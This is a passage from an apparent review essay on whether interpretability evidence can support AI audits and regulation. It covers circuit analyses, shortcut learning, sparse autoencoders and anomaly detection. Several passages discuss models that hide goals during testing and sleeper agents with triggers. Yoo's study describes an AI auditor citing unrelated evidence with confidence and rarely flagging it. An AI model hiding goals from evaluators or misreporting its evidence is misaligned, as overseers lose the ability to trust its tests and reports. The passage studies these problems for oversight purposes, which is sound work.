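Mahale proposes that companies should be allowed to file a statement only if a large enough share of the defensible analyses lead to it. Mahale tried thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%, but only 41.1% of the analyses led to the most common statement. Mahale also wrote a version for people affected by a decision. It describes the part of the input that mattered most, which is closer to what Article 86 requires. Even with only two possible statements of this kind, 39.5% of pairs disagreed.

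As the first table shows, a regulator couldn't solve the problem by standardising a single choice, and might standardise the wrong one. The combination of replacement signal and altered prompts accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size. The scoring method accounted for less than 1%, but it had by far the largest effect on the statements.

### Circuit size and random circuits

Some of the disagreement comes only from the circuits' size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. To remove this effect, Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The analyses then disagreed about the layers in 27.1% of pairs, still above the 20% limit Mahale had set beforehand.

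That figure includes the circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 connections, which all led to the same statement, probably because circuits that large include nearly every component. Without them, about 45% of pairs of same-sized circuits differ on the main version of the statement, based on Mahale's results for each size.

On the other hand, a third of the statements came from circuits of ten connections, which got only about 51% of the examples right. A careful auditor would probably reject such a circuit, so the pool includes some analyses that are hard to defend. But even at 1,000 connections, 51% of pairs disagreed.

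Mahale also ran the program on random circuits of the same sizes. Overall, these disagreed in 67.7% of pairs, slightly less often than the discovered circuits. That comparison is misleading because a random circuit of 1,000 connections or more touches every component and so always leads to the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. The software does find something real about the model, but not reliably enough for a filing.

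The different circuits don't appear to be interchangeable. Their disagreement might not matter much if they were different routes to the same computation, so Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly what their overall accuracy would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

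The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned a replication on a second model but not yet run it. A larger model has more components, which could make agreement easier or harder. Mahale also measured disagreement over a description rather than a pass-or-fail verdict. Two auditors who located a model's use of race in different layers would still agree that the model uses race. They would be more likely to disagree on a verdict that depends on how the model combines its inputs or on whether a mechanism is absent.

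Mahale would have companies list the defensible choices, publish the program that writes the statement, and report how many of the analyses agree. This would improve on a single unexplained result, and the regulator wouldn't have to decide which choice is right. However, a company that wrote its own list could raise the agreement by including many nearly identical settings. Agreement also wouldn't establish construct validity, since every analysis could share the same mistake.

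### Several explanations for one network

Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for a good explanation rule out all but one. They used networks small enough to check almost every possibility.

One network computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Among the ways to compute it are:

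- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas always give the same answer but reach it through different intermediate steps. The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues searched it for parts that could compute XOR on their own and found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its units as logical steps and found an average of 536 that fitted the activations.

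They also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested two algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly. They found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network's units so that swapping activations always had the predicted effect.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but only up to about four tasks.

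These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but think anyone who expects this should explain why.

How much this matters to an auditor depends on the requirement. In the earlier hiring example, a program approved applicants when exactly one of two steps, *u* and *v*, was on, and *u* closely tracked the applicant's sex. The program's decision would depend on *u* whichever formula it used, so two auditors would agree. But if a policy banned an intermediate step, such as checking whether *u* and *v* are both on, the first formula would break the policy and the second would not. If a network fits both formulas, two auditors could defend different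 verdicts.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. The standard account of a good mapping is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply to networks and brains. If τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's state, and ω translates a change *i* to the network into a change to the algorithm, then the two must satisfy

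τ(network after change *i*) = algorithm after change ω(*i*)

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change first and then making it in the algorithm.

They illustrate this with a network that has four inputs. It checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, then outputs whether the two results are the same. Two of its units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). If the first two inputs match, both units are 0, and otherwise one is positive. An auditor can therefore read "the first pair matches" from whether the units are equal. To test this reading, the auditor could copy the two units' values from a run where the first two inputs match into a run where they don't. The network should then give the output it would give if the first pair matched.

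Even a correct mapping can be consistent with more than one algorithm. Suppose one algorithm works out *P* (whether the first pair matches) and *Q* (whether the second pair matches), then compares them. Another works out *P* and the final answer *R* directly, then copies *R* to the output. *P* and *R* together determine *Q*, so Geiger and colleagues can turn either algorithm into the other by relabelling the steps, which means that whether the network "has a step for *Q*" depends on the labels.

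Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove the much stronger result that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so the activations identify the input. A complicated enough mapping can then carry out the algorithm itself and label each activation with the values it computes, in which case the match reveals nothing about the network.

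They confirmed this on the same name-completion task that Mahale used. With flexible mappings, language models with random, untrained settings matched an algorithm for the task in 100% of swaps. The smallest trained models also matched it, although they can't do the task. An auditor with a flexible enough mapping could therefore appear to show that a triage model follows the hospital's clinical rules even if it has learned nothing about medicine. Flexible probes have a similar problem, because they can learn random labels.

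### Narrowing the choice

One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, as most researchers do. These in effect treat each step of the algorithm as a set of directions in the activations. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the trivial result, but they point to growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which an auditor limited to linear mappings would miss. They see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. However, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity of the mapping may itself be informative. An auditor could also run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model and discount any match that appears there too.

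Geiger and colleagues argue that the choice of mapping is best considered together with generalization and prediction. An auditor could apply this by fitting a mapping to some patients' records and testing whether it predicts the effects of swaps for other patients.

Another approach is to lay down axioms, or conditions that every interpretation must meet. In their test of logical interpretations, Méloux and colleagues required the algorithm to agree with the network at every step, not just at the output, but each XOR circuit still had hundreds of interpretations. They suggest stricter conditions from causal abstraction. An explanation would have to account for every state of the network, and a researcher who left a component out would have to show that it has no relevant effect. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter either, because several may be equally simple, and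 one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an explanation.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether anyone needs a unique explanation. An engineer may only want to predict and change what the model does. Similarly, two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Prediction and control may be enough for an employer that wants to stop a model from using race. If an edit removes the gap between groups in every test, it matters little which of several circuits caused it.

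Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan, and two explanations predict the lender's decisions equally well, but one is based on the applicant's income and the other on their postcode. The applicant would appeal on different grounds depending on which explanation the lender sent. Article 86 requires the lender to explain the main elements of the decision actually taken, and an explanation chosen from several equally predictive ones might not do that.

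### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

Auditors can also reach the same conclusion without using the evidence properly. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small AI model, Qwen 2.5 7B, act as the auditor and write reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Each report had to identify the issues in the passage, such as who must do what, and cite evidence. The model wrote one report on each passage under each of ten conditions that differed only in the evidence, for a total of 600 reports.

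Some of the evidence, such as selected sentences and notes, came from the passage itself. The internal evidence came from running the passage through another model, Gemma 2 2B. It included labelled autoencoder features, the words the model seemed to be predicting at intermediate layers, and the effects of changing its activations. In one condition, Yoo secretly gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage.

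Human reviewers scored the reports for four of the conditions from 1 to 5. A high score is good in every column except the last:

| Evidence given to the auditor | Correct | Tied to the text | Useful | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

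With evidence from the wrong passage, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. These reports were largely right about the policy but cited evidence unrelated to it. For example, the report on a passage about confidentiality and complaints was partly right but cited evidence about transparency. Only 3 of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

Counting citations would not have revealed that the internal evidence came from the wrong passage. The auditor cited about ten items per report with evidence from either the right or the wrong passage, compared with about four when it had only notes. It cited 93% of the autoencoder features from the right passage and 96% of those from the wrong one, perhaps because the features' labels were easy to read.

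The 39 reports are less surprising than they sound. Every report in that condition got the worst possible misuse score, because the average was 5.00, so the figure of 39 only counts how many were also largely correct. The auditor could be correct without any internal evidence because the answer was in the passage. An auditor checking whether a triage model uses insurance status would have no text to fall back on. With the wrong evidence, that auditor might make obvious mistakes or write an equally confident report that nobody could easily correct.

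Yoo tested only one auditor, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and did not test whether people would make the same mistake. The auditor wrote the most useful reports when it had both kinds of evidence, but it then had about 23 items instead of 3, so the improvement may have come from quantity. Still, any audit team could copy the wrong-passage condition with little effort. If a team's report barely changes when someone secretly swaps in evidence from another model, the internal evidence contributed little to its conclusions.

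### Whether internal evidence should decide deployment

Despite these results, Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulators still need internal evidence for some requirements. A model that hides a goal during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one, so more testing can't distinguish them. Governments increasingly require evidence on this kind of question, but after reviewing 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, Seth and Sankarapu conclude that many assume a level of access to models that outside evaluators don't have. In California, for example, the governor vetoed a bill that would have required an outside party to assess safety. The law that replaced it still covers catastrophic risks but doesn't require an outside assessment.

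They don't want to make internal evidence compulsory yet. They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. The developer supports the claim with three kinds of evidence:

- a probe that detects the relevant requests with an AUC of at least 0.95
- an intervention that identifies components whose removal makes the model refuse much less often
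- a comparison showing that the relevant direction or circuit appeared during safety training

An independent verifier repeats all three in a secure computing environment and publishes the result, even if the attempt fails. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, at least for probes and smaller interventions, but not yet for the largest models.

They think the most serious objection is that internal evidence could be as unreliable as behavioural tests while looking more scientific. They answer that three methods are unlikely to fail in the same way. If the trial shows that verifiers can't reproduce the evidence, they think governments should require developers to make weaker claims rather than accept weaker proof.

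Mahale's results suggest a flaw in this design. The verifier reruns the developer's own published code, so the two should agree even if another defensible analysis would give a different answer. The trial would be more informative if the verifier also varied the settings. The AUC threshold is also weak protection, because a probe can have a high AUC and still miss many cases, as the AgentDecept probe for false statements did.

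Konrad and colleagues argue instead that permission to deploy should apply to a particular use of a model and depend on six conditions. The use must stay within a defined domain, outsiders must be able to check it, someone must monitor it after release, a named party must be accountable for it, affected people must be able to appeal, and there must be a procedure for withdrawing permission. Failing any one of these would block deployment. Internal evidence would count alongside behavioural tests, independent review, and the views of experts and affected people.

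They argue partly that a model can be good at one task and bad at a very similar one. In one experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Understanding a model's mechanism in general is therefore not enough to decide whether a hospital should use it for triage. They also point out that with surgeons, hospitals rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability, and the power to take away a licence, and nobody demands a theory of the surgeon's brain.

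Konrad and colleagues also cite the exaggerated 53-point gap between a clinical model's internal knowledge and its answers, but their argument doesn't depend on it. A bigger problem is that the safeguards they favour are often missing. In a review they cite of 692 AI medical devices approved in the US, only 62 had documents that included a study to monitor the device after release. In New York City, employers must commission a bias audit of automated hiring tools, but a bad audit result doesn't force them to stop using the tool, and rejected applicants have no real way to appeal.

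The comparison with surgeons works best when failures become visible and the authorities can respond in time. If a triage model starts to disadvantage uninsured patients, a hospital that monitors its decisions can notice and withdraw the model, though some patients will already have suffered, as they do with a bad surgeon. But a hidden goal might cause no visible failures until the model has a chance to do something irreversible. Seth and Sankarapu give a similar answer to people who cite aviation and medical devices as precedents for AI. In those industries, they say, engineers understand the ways a product can fail, and physics or chemistry limits what can happen.

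The two sides disagree less about hidden goals than their titles suggest. Konrad and colleagues accept that examining a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that such evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. Their only objection is to letting it decide every deployment. But they also require that outsiders be able to check a deployment independently, and if other circuits behave like those in Mahale's study, circuit evidence can't yet provide that check. If nobody can check a use, they would not let the model act on its own, only advise a named person who is accountable for the decision.

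## What a list of requirements leaves out

Even if every auditor got the same results, an audit would cover only the concepts that somebody had thought to list. Some lists name the concepts a model must not use, as the US credit rules do, while others name the only concepts it may use, as the clinical requirement does on a strict reading. If a triage model uses the colour of a patient's shoes and neither kind of list mentions shoes, the model complies with the list of forbidden concepts but violates the list of permitted ones.

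A permitted list is also harder to check, because an auditor has to label every part of the model's computation that affects the decision. The *unlabelled remainder* is the part of that computation that matches no concept on the list.

### A verdict with 35% unlabelled

Suppose an auditor measures how much each part of a triage model contributes to its decisions. Permitted concepts such as vital signs account for 55%, and insurance status, which the hospital forbids, accounts for 10%. The other 35% comes from activity that the auditor can't match to anything on the hospital's lists of permitted and forbidden concepts.

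If the hospital allows forbidden concepts at most 5% of the influence, the model fails, because they already have 10% and the remainder can only add to that. If the rule instead requires at least 80% of the influence to come from permitted concepts, the auditor can't give a verdict, because the true figure could be anywhere from 55%, if none of the remainder is permitted, to 90%, if all of it is. The auditor would have to show either that at least 25 of the remaining 35 points are permitted, which would pass the model, or that more than 10 are not, which would fail it.

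Now suppose the developer removes the influence of insurance status and everything else keeps its proportions. Permitted concepts then account for 55/90, or 61%, and the remainder for 39%:

| Rule | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% from forbidden concepts | Fail (at least 10%) | No violation found (true share 0 to 39%) |
| At least 80% from permitted concepts | Undecided (55 to 90%) | Undecided (61 to 100%) |
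| Only permitted concepts | Fail (10% is forbidden) | Undecided (61 to 100%) |

Even when an audit finds no violation, the remainder could still contain a forbidden concept that the auditor failed to recognise, or a proxy for insurance such as the patient's employer. Most companies would probably report "no violation found" as a pass.

### Oxen, palm trees and watermarks

Dreyer and colleagues, who audited the skin-cancer model, also examined a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They wrote 56 labels for the class "ox", from "horns" and "hooves" to "plowing" and "mythology". They gave each relevant neuron the closest label if it fitted better than an empty text.

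Some of the neurons matched nothing. The researchers looked at the images that activated these neurons most and found one neuron for Indian people, one for palm trees and one for watermarks. All three tend to appear with oxen in ImageNet, whose ox photos often show farmers ploughing fields, palm trees in the background or the photographer's name printed across the picture. The neuron for Indian people also contributed to the classes "butcher shop" and "rickshaw", and the one for watermarks to "bulletproof vest".

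A person inspected these neurons only because no label fitted them. With 56 labels, including "texture", "sky" and "white", a neuron can easily match one by accident, and then nobody inspects it. This may have happened in the paper, which gives the number 179 both to the neuron for Indian people and to a neuron in the same layer that it describes as responding to long fur. The repeated number could be a misprint, or one neuron could respond to both.

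Labels are also much less reliable in the early layers. Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures of each label and measured how strongly a neuron responded to its own label compared with the others. With ImageNet's class names as labels, their method scored 0.754 in the last of the network's four blocks, where random labels scored 0.055. In the first block, the scores were 0.577 and 0.482. An auditor could label every neuron in the first block and still understand little of what the block does.

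The researchers then listed the newly found concepts as spurious and tested whether they affected the network's output. They used an image generator to make pictures of palm trees, carts or Indian people without an ox, and compared the network's "ox" scores for these pictures with its scores for real photographs of oxen. For each concept alone, the AUC was above 0.98, so a real ox nearly always scored higher. For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five guesses for more than half of them. With a savanna in place of the palm trees, the AUC fell below 0.9.

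An auditor who tested the forbidden items one at a time, with a limit of 0.95, would have passed all three and missed the combination. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since a list of 20 items has more than a million combinations. The auditor would also have to check the generated pictures, because an image generator trained on photographs of oxen pulling carts may well draw an ox that nobody asked for.

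### Lists for 26 more classes

Dreyer and colleagues repeated the audit for 26 other classes, and in each one at least one relevant neuron matched no valid concept. The network used snow to recognise shovels, children to recognise screwdrivers, and Black people to recognise steel drums.

How bad the network looks depends on the lists, which have about 15 phrases per class and are inconsistent. The red fox list includes "running through snow" and the pier list includes "open water view", but snow counts against the network when the object is a shovel. The harp list includes "delicate string tension", which a photograph can hardly show. Longer lists would have made the same network look better, although a sensible list for screwdrivers probably still wouldn't include a child.

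The size of the remainder also varies between networks. In VGG-16, an older network, many neurons matched neither the valid nor the spurious phrases. Some responded to several unrelated things, which is an obstacle to any audit. Others responded to something abstract, such as a silvery texture, which might be a good clue to a steel drum. More accurate networks with more neurons per layer generally matched the valid lists better. A rule based on a permitted list therefore partly measures how easy a network is to label, and a model could fail it without using anything objectionable.

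### Many models fit the same data

Training data generally don't determine what a model relies on, which makes a list of requirements harder to complete. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The models in each set had similar scores on the usual test, but some image classifiers performed better than others on corrupted pictures, some models for eye disease performed better with a different type of camera, and some language models relied more on gender cues.

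The data and the training method don't determine which of many equally accurate models will result, a problem D'Amour and colleagues call *underspecification*. An auditor may therefore find that a list based on one version of a model doesn't suit the next. A hospital that retrains its triage model on the same records with the same code could get the same accuracy but different mechanisms.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

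Researchers call a cue such as the palm tree a *shortcut* because it predicts the right answer in the training data without being a sound reason for it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a developer removes one shortcut and leaves another. They made pictures of cars for a network to sort into urban types, such as sedans, and country types, such as trucks. Each picture had a background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time.

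After ordinary training, the network was right 97.6% of the time on pictures with the same proportions. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. The two separate losses add up to only 26.5 points, so testing each cue alone would badly underestimate their joint effect. The shares in the triage example have the same weakness, because they are based on the assumption that influences add up to 100%.

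Li and colleagues then tried four methods that use labels for a shortcut to stop a network from learning it. The table shows the one with the most extreme results, which resamples the training pictures so that the labelled cue no longer predicts the type of car:

| Shortcuts labelled | Accuracy overall | Change when only the background misleads | Change when only the object misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
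| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 |
| Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 |
| Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 |

Labelling only the object solved the problem with objects but made the problem with backgrounds about four times worse. Once the object was useless as a clue, the network relied on the background, which still predicted the answer 95% of the time. All four methods had this effect to some degree, making the loss from the unlabelled shortcut 1.2 to 3.9 times as large as under ordinary training.

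So it was optimistic to assume in the triage example that everything else keeps its proportions. If the developer retrains the model to ignore insurance status, it might rely more on the patient's employer. An audit against the forbidden list would then show an improvement, although the influence had only moved to a factor that isn't on the list.

Labelling both shortcuts worked, but it required knowing about both. Li and colleagues also found another shortcut in ImageNet. Many of the dataset's photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark naming a carton factory or its contact person. Adding a watermark to the test pictures lowered the accuracy of the models they tested by 10.7 points on average, and that of ResNet-50, a standard network, by 26.7. Earlier work had missed this shortcut even though ImageNet was the most popular benchmark in the field and researchers had already studied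 how ImageNet models rely on backgrounds and textures.

Their own remedy trains a separate output layer for each kind of shortcut and lets the network choose among them. On car pictures with two misleading cues, it cut the loss of accuracy from 69.2 points to 5.9. However, this remedy also starts from a list, because the developer has to say in advance which kinds of shortcut to expect.

*MiMu* (2025) reports that image models rely more on strong shortcuts, such as backgrounds, than on weak ones, such as watermarks. When the training pictures contained both, the models relied less on the background than when it was the only shortcut. Cues seem to compete, which would explain why models rely more on one when another is removed.

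Weak shortcuts are also hard to remove. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared several methods and found little benefit when the misleading correlation was moderate. On altered images of handwritten digits, no method helped much until the correlation exceeded 85%, and at 95% most raised the AUC by roughly 5 to 10 points. It is hard, too, to predict which shortcut will dominate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure of how readily a network learns a given shortcut, but when the data contain several shortcuts, the measure can't detect one that the network learns later than another.

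### Searching for concepts that nobody listed

Sparse autoencoders might help fill gaps in a list of requirements, because they learn features without anyone naming the concepts first. Their record so far is mixed. They did worse than simpler detectors in AxBench, and no better than ordinary probes in a separate comparison on 113 classification tasks.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that these tests all begin with a concept somebody has already named. Autoencoders are at a disadvantage in such tests because their copy of an activation contains less information than the original. But nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, and Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are useful for finding such concepts.

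They describe a method that Movva and colleagues used to find out what makes people click on headlines. It has three steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts.
2. Select the features that best predict the outcome, in this case clicks.
3. Have a language model label those features.

This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model for ideas, and people rated them as more helpful. In another project, Movva and colleagues looked for features that predict which of two AI answers people prefer. They found that in some of the data, people tended to choose toxic answers and reject answers that stressed environmental sustainability. An auditor might have thought to check for toxicity, but probably not for sustainability.

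A hospital could use the same steps with its triage model's decisions as the outcome. If a feature gets the label "arrived by ambulance", the auditor can mark the ambulance arrivals in the records and check whether they predict the decisions. The auditor then no longer needs the feature, so it matters less if it was unreliable. A further test is needed to show that the model uses ambulance arrival, because these patients also tend to have abnormal vital signs, and the model may be using those instead. *UNMASK* (2026) combines the two steps, discovery and causal verification, for text classifiers.

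These checks rule out false leads, but they can't reveal a concept that the autoencoder never isolated. For example, Tripathy and Buckmann found no feature that clearly represented race in the mortgage model, even though the model's activations differed between Black and white applicants' names.

The features also depend on which autoencoder is used. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose on autoencoders that learn different features from the same data. It also cites work on *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. For example, a feature for insurance might stay inactive on notes about Medicaid because another feature covers Medicaid. An auditor who read only the insurance feature's label would think the model ignored those notes.

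Training several autoencoders would help, and the overlap between the concepts they find could suggest how many are missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose one autoencoder yields 40 relevant concepts and another 50, with 25 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 50 / 25 = 80. The auditor has found 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 of these, so about 15 are missing. However, the estimate assumes that all concepts are equally easy to find. If some are hard for any autoencoder to isolate, and these are the ones an auditor should worry about, the true number is higher.

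### How much the named concepts explain

An auditor can also estimate the size of the remainder without finding out what it contains. In 2020, Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score. The auditor reduces each activation to its scores on the named concepts, rebuilds an activation from those scores alone, and lets the rest of the model decide. Then

completeness = (accuracy with concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of guessing)

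If accuracy is 90% for the full model, 50% for guessing, and 82% for the concepts alone, completeness is (82 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 80%.

A high score can still hide a violation, for two reasons. First, the score is an average. In the earlier triage example, insurance status changed 40 decisions in 1,000, so an explanation that accounted for the other 960 would score very well. Second, permitted concepts can predict a decision without causing it. If uninsured patients tend to come in with particular symptoms, an auditor could reconstruct many of the model's decisions from those symptoms, even though the model had used insurance status.

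With a sparse autoencoder, part of the remainder is easy to calculate. It is the error *e*, the difference between the activation and the autoencoder's copy:

*e* = *h* − D*z*

A small reconstruction error can still matter. In the mortgage model, the average difference between the activations for Black and white applicants' names was about 1% of the activations' size. Researchers usually measure reconstruction by squared size, and 1% squared is 0.01%, so an autoencoder that captured 99.9% of the squared size could lose that difference entirely. Losing it would probably have done little harm in this model, but nobody could have known that from the 99.9% figure alone.

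Testing the error directly is more informative. The auditor keeps the autoencoder's copy of one patient's activation, adds the error from another patient's, and checks whether the decision changes. If it does, something in the unlabelled part matters, though the test doesn't identify what. The error may still matter for other patients even if this decision stays the same. It probably matters a good deal in large language models, since the readable substitutes that Barez and colleagues describe often changed the model's top prediction.

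### Flagging unusual activity

*Anomaly detection* needs no labels for concepts. The auditor collects activations on inputs that people have checked and trust, then flags any new input whose activations look different. A common measure uses the mean μ and covariance Σ of the trusted activations:

score = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)

The covariance matters because two values can each be ordinary on their own but unusual together. Suppose two internal numbers each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on trusted records, and tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A record with the values (2, 2) gets a score of about 4, and one with (2, −2) gets 80. Each number is equally far from its mean in both records, but trusted records almost never have one number this far above its mean and the other this far below.

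This could help detect hidden goals that become active only in certain circumstances. The sleeper agents with the 2024 trigger might stand out if all the trusted prompts were from 2023. The auditor wouldn't need to know what the trigger was, only that the trusted prompts didn't contain it.

However, any mechanism already active on the trusted inputs will look normal. The palm-tree neuron would not be flagged, because ImageNet's own photographs of oxen activate it. A triage model that factored in every patient's insurance would never be flagged either.

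False alarms are also likely, because much of what is new is harmless. A rare disease, a redesigned form or a note in Portuguese could produce unusual activations. A hospital could reduce false alarms by adding more kinds of records to the trusted set, but each addition makes it more likely that the set includes records that activate the mechanism the auditor is looking for.

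## Whether acceptable mechanisms can be specified in advance

Dreyer and colleagues added palm trees to their list of spurious concepts only after they found a neuron that responded to them. They were unlikely to have listed them earlier, because few people would guess that a network uses palm trees to recognise an ox. But an auditor who can add to the list after looking inside a model can also remove items to suit that model, which makes the list a weak requirement.

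### One requirement, many mechanisms

More than one computation can usually satisfy a requirement. The small XOR networks each had hundreds of valid interpretations, and researchers have run into the same problem without looking for it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that each seemed valid but contradicted each other.

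The same simple operation can also take very different forms within a single model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studied how a model the size of GPT-2 closes quotation marks and brackets. Both tasks come down to finding the opening symbol and copying its type. For quotation marks, a circuit of 17 connections gave the right answer on 511 of 512 new prompts. The bracket circuit got all 512 right, but only after it had grown to 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads. A policy that required a small, readable circuit would accept the quotation-mark circuit and reject the bracket circuit, although they do the same job.

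As with the XOR formulas, this is mostly a problem for requirements that prescribe intermediate steps. An employer can still ban the use of race without knowing how the model works.

### Concepts that people and models may not share

Even a simple ban can be checked inside a model only if something in the model corresponds to what the ban names. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues described a related problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to find out what a model represents about the world when people can't check the answer themselves. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates their distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence.

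A probe trained on nurses' labels might learn to detect patients in danger, or it might learn to detect whatever makes a nurse suspect danger. The two kinds of probe give the same output whenever the nurses are right, so nobody can tell from the training examples which one the probe has become. They give different outputs when the activations reflect a danger that a nurse would miss, and those are the cases where the hospital most needs the probe.

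The problem gets harder if the model's ontology, the categories it divides the world into, differs from ours. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats the subject mathematically but leaves out this difficulty by assuming that the developers and the AI use the same variables. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found fairly mild mismatches in two early language models. ELMo had a recognisable category for people and BERT had one for dates, but both split the basic roles in a sentence, such as who acts and who is acted on, into many finer ones.

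Finer categories needn't defeat an auditor, who can add them together. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents translation between ontologies as a linear map Ψ:

human concepts = Ψ(model's features)

If a model has one feature for a fast pulse and another for low blood pressure, "abnormal vital signs" might be their sum. But people usually understand only some cases, and more than one translation may fit those. If pulse and pressure are either both abnormal or both normal in every case that clinicians have checked, twice the pulse feature fits their judgements as well as the sum does. For a new patient with low pressure and a normal pulse, however, the sum would be 1 and twice the pulse feature would be 0. The paper shows that, under its assumptions, this ambiguity vanishes if the cases people understand are varied enough.

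Whether a good translation exists is partly an empirical question, and *Natural Latents* (2025) is fairly optimistic. It points out that today's networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and that separately built networks largely converge on similar ones, though it accepts that two models can make identical predictions with radically different internal structures. The ontology problem is therefore a weak reason to give up on concepts such as sex or blood pressure, which people write about constantly, but a stronger reason for doubt about concealment or goals, where nobody is sure what the model's version would look like.

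### Criteria that change as people look

For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners develop automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Most worked on a task in which the model had to pick out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded. The researchers call this *criteria drift*.

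Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two practitioners first required every entity to be a proper noun but, after seeing the model's output, wanted to require only that most were. Two others interpreted a ban on hashtags differently. One didn't want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The software wrote the same check for both. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a participant who was unsure about hashtags.

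Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and mostly one task. The participants were also judging text they could read for themselves. Criteria might well drift more when auditors judge activations, because auditors have less idea beforehand of what they will find and have to interpret a feature before judging it.

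However, the practitioners were working out their own preferences, so they were entitled to change their minds. An auditor applying a statute or a hospital's policy is not. An auditor who replaces "all" with "most" because it seems more realistic has rewritten the policy. The study gives good reason to expect that auditors will want to revise their criteria, but it doesn't show that they should have the final say.

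### Judging features after finding them

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested what people can achieve by judging a mechanism after they have found it. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, as it read short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. The researchers then took four steps:

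1. They found the circuit behind the classifier's accuracy, which contained 67 sparse autoencoder features.
2. They read the texts that activated each feature most, looked at which words became more or less likely when they removed it, and judged whether it was relevant to the task. They rejected 55 features, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies.
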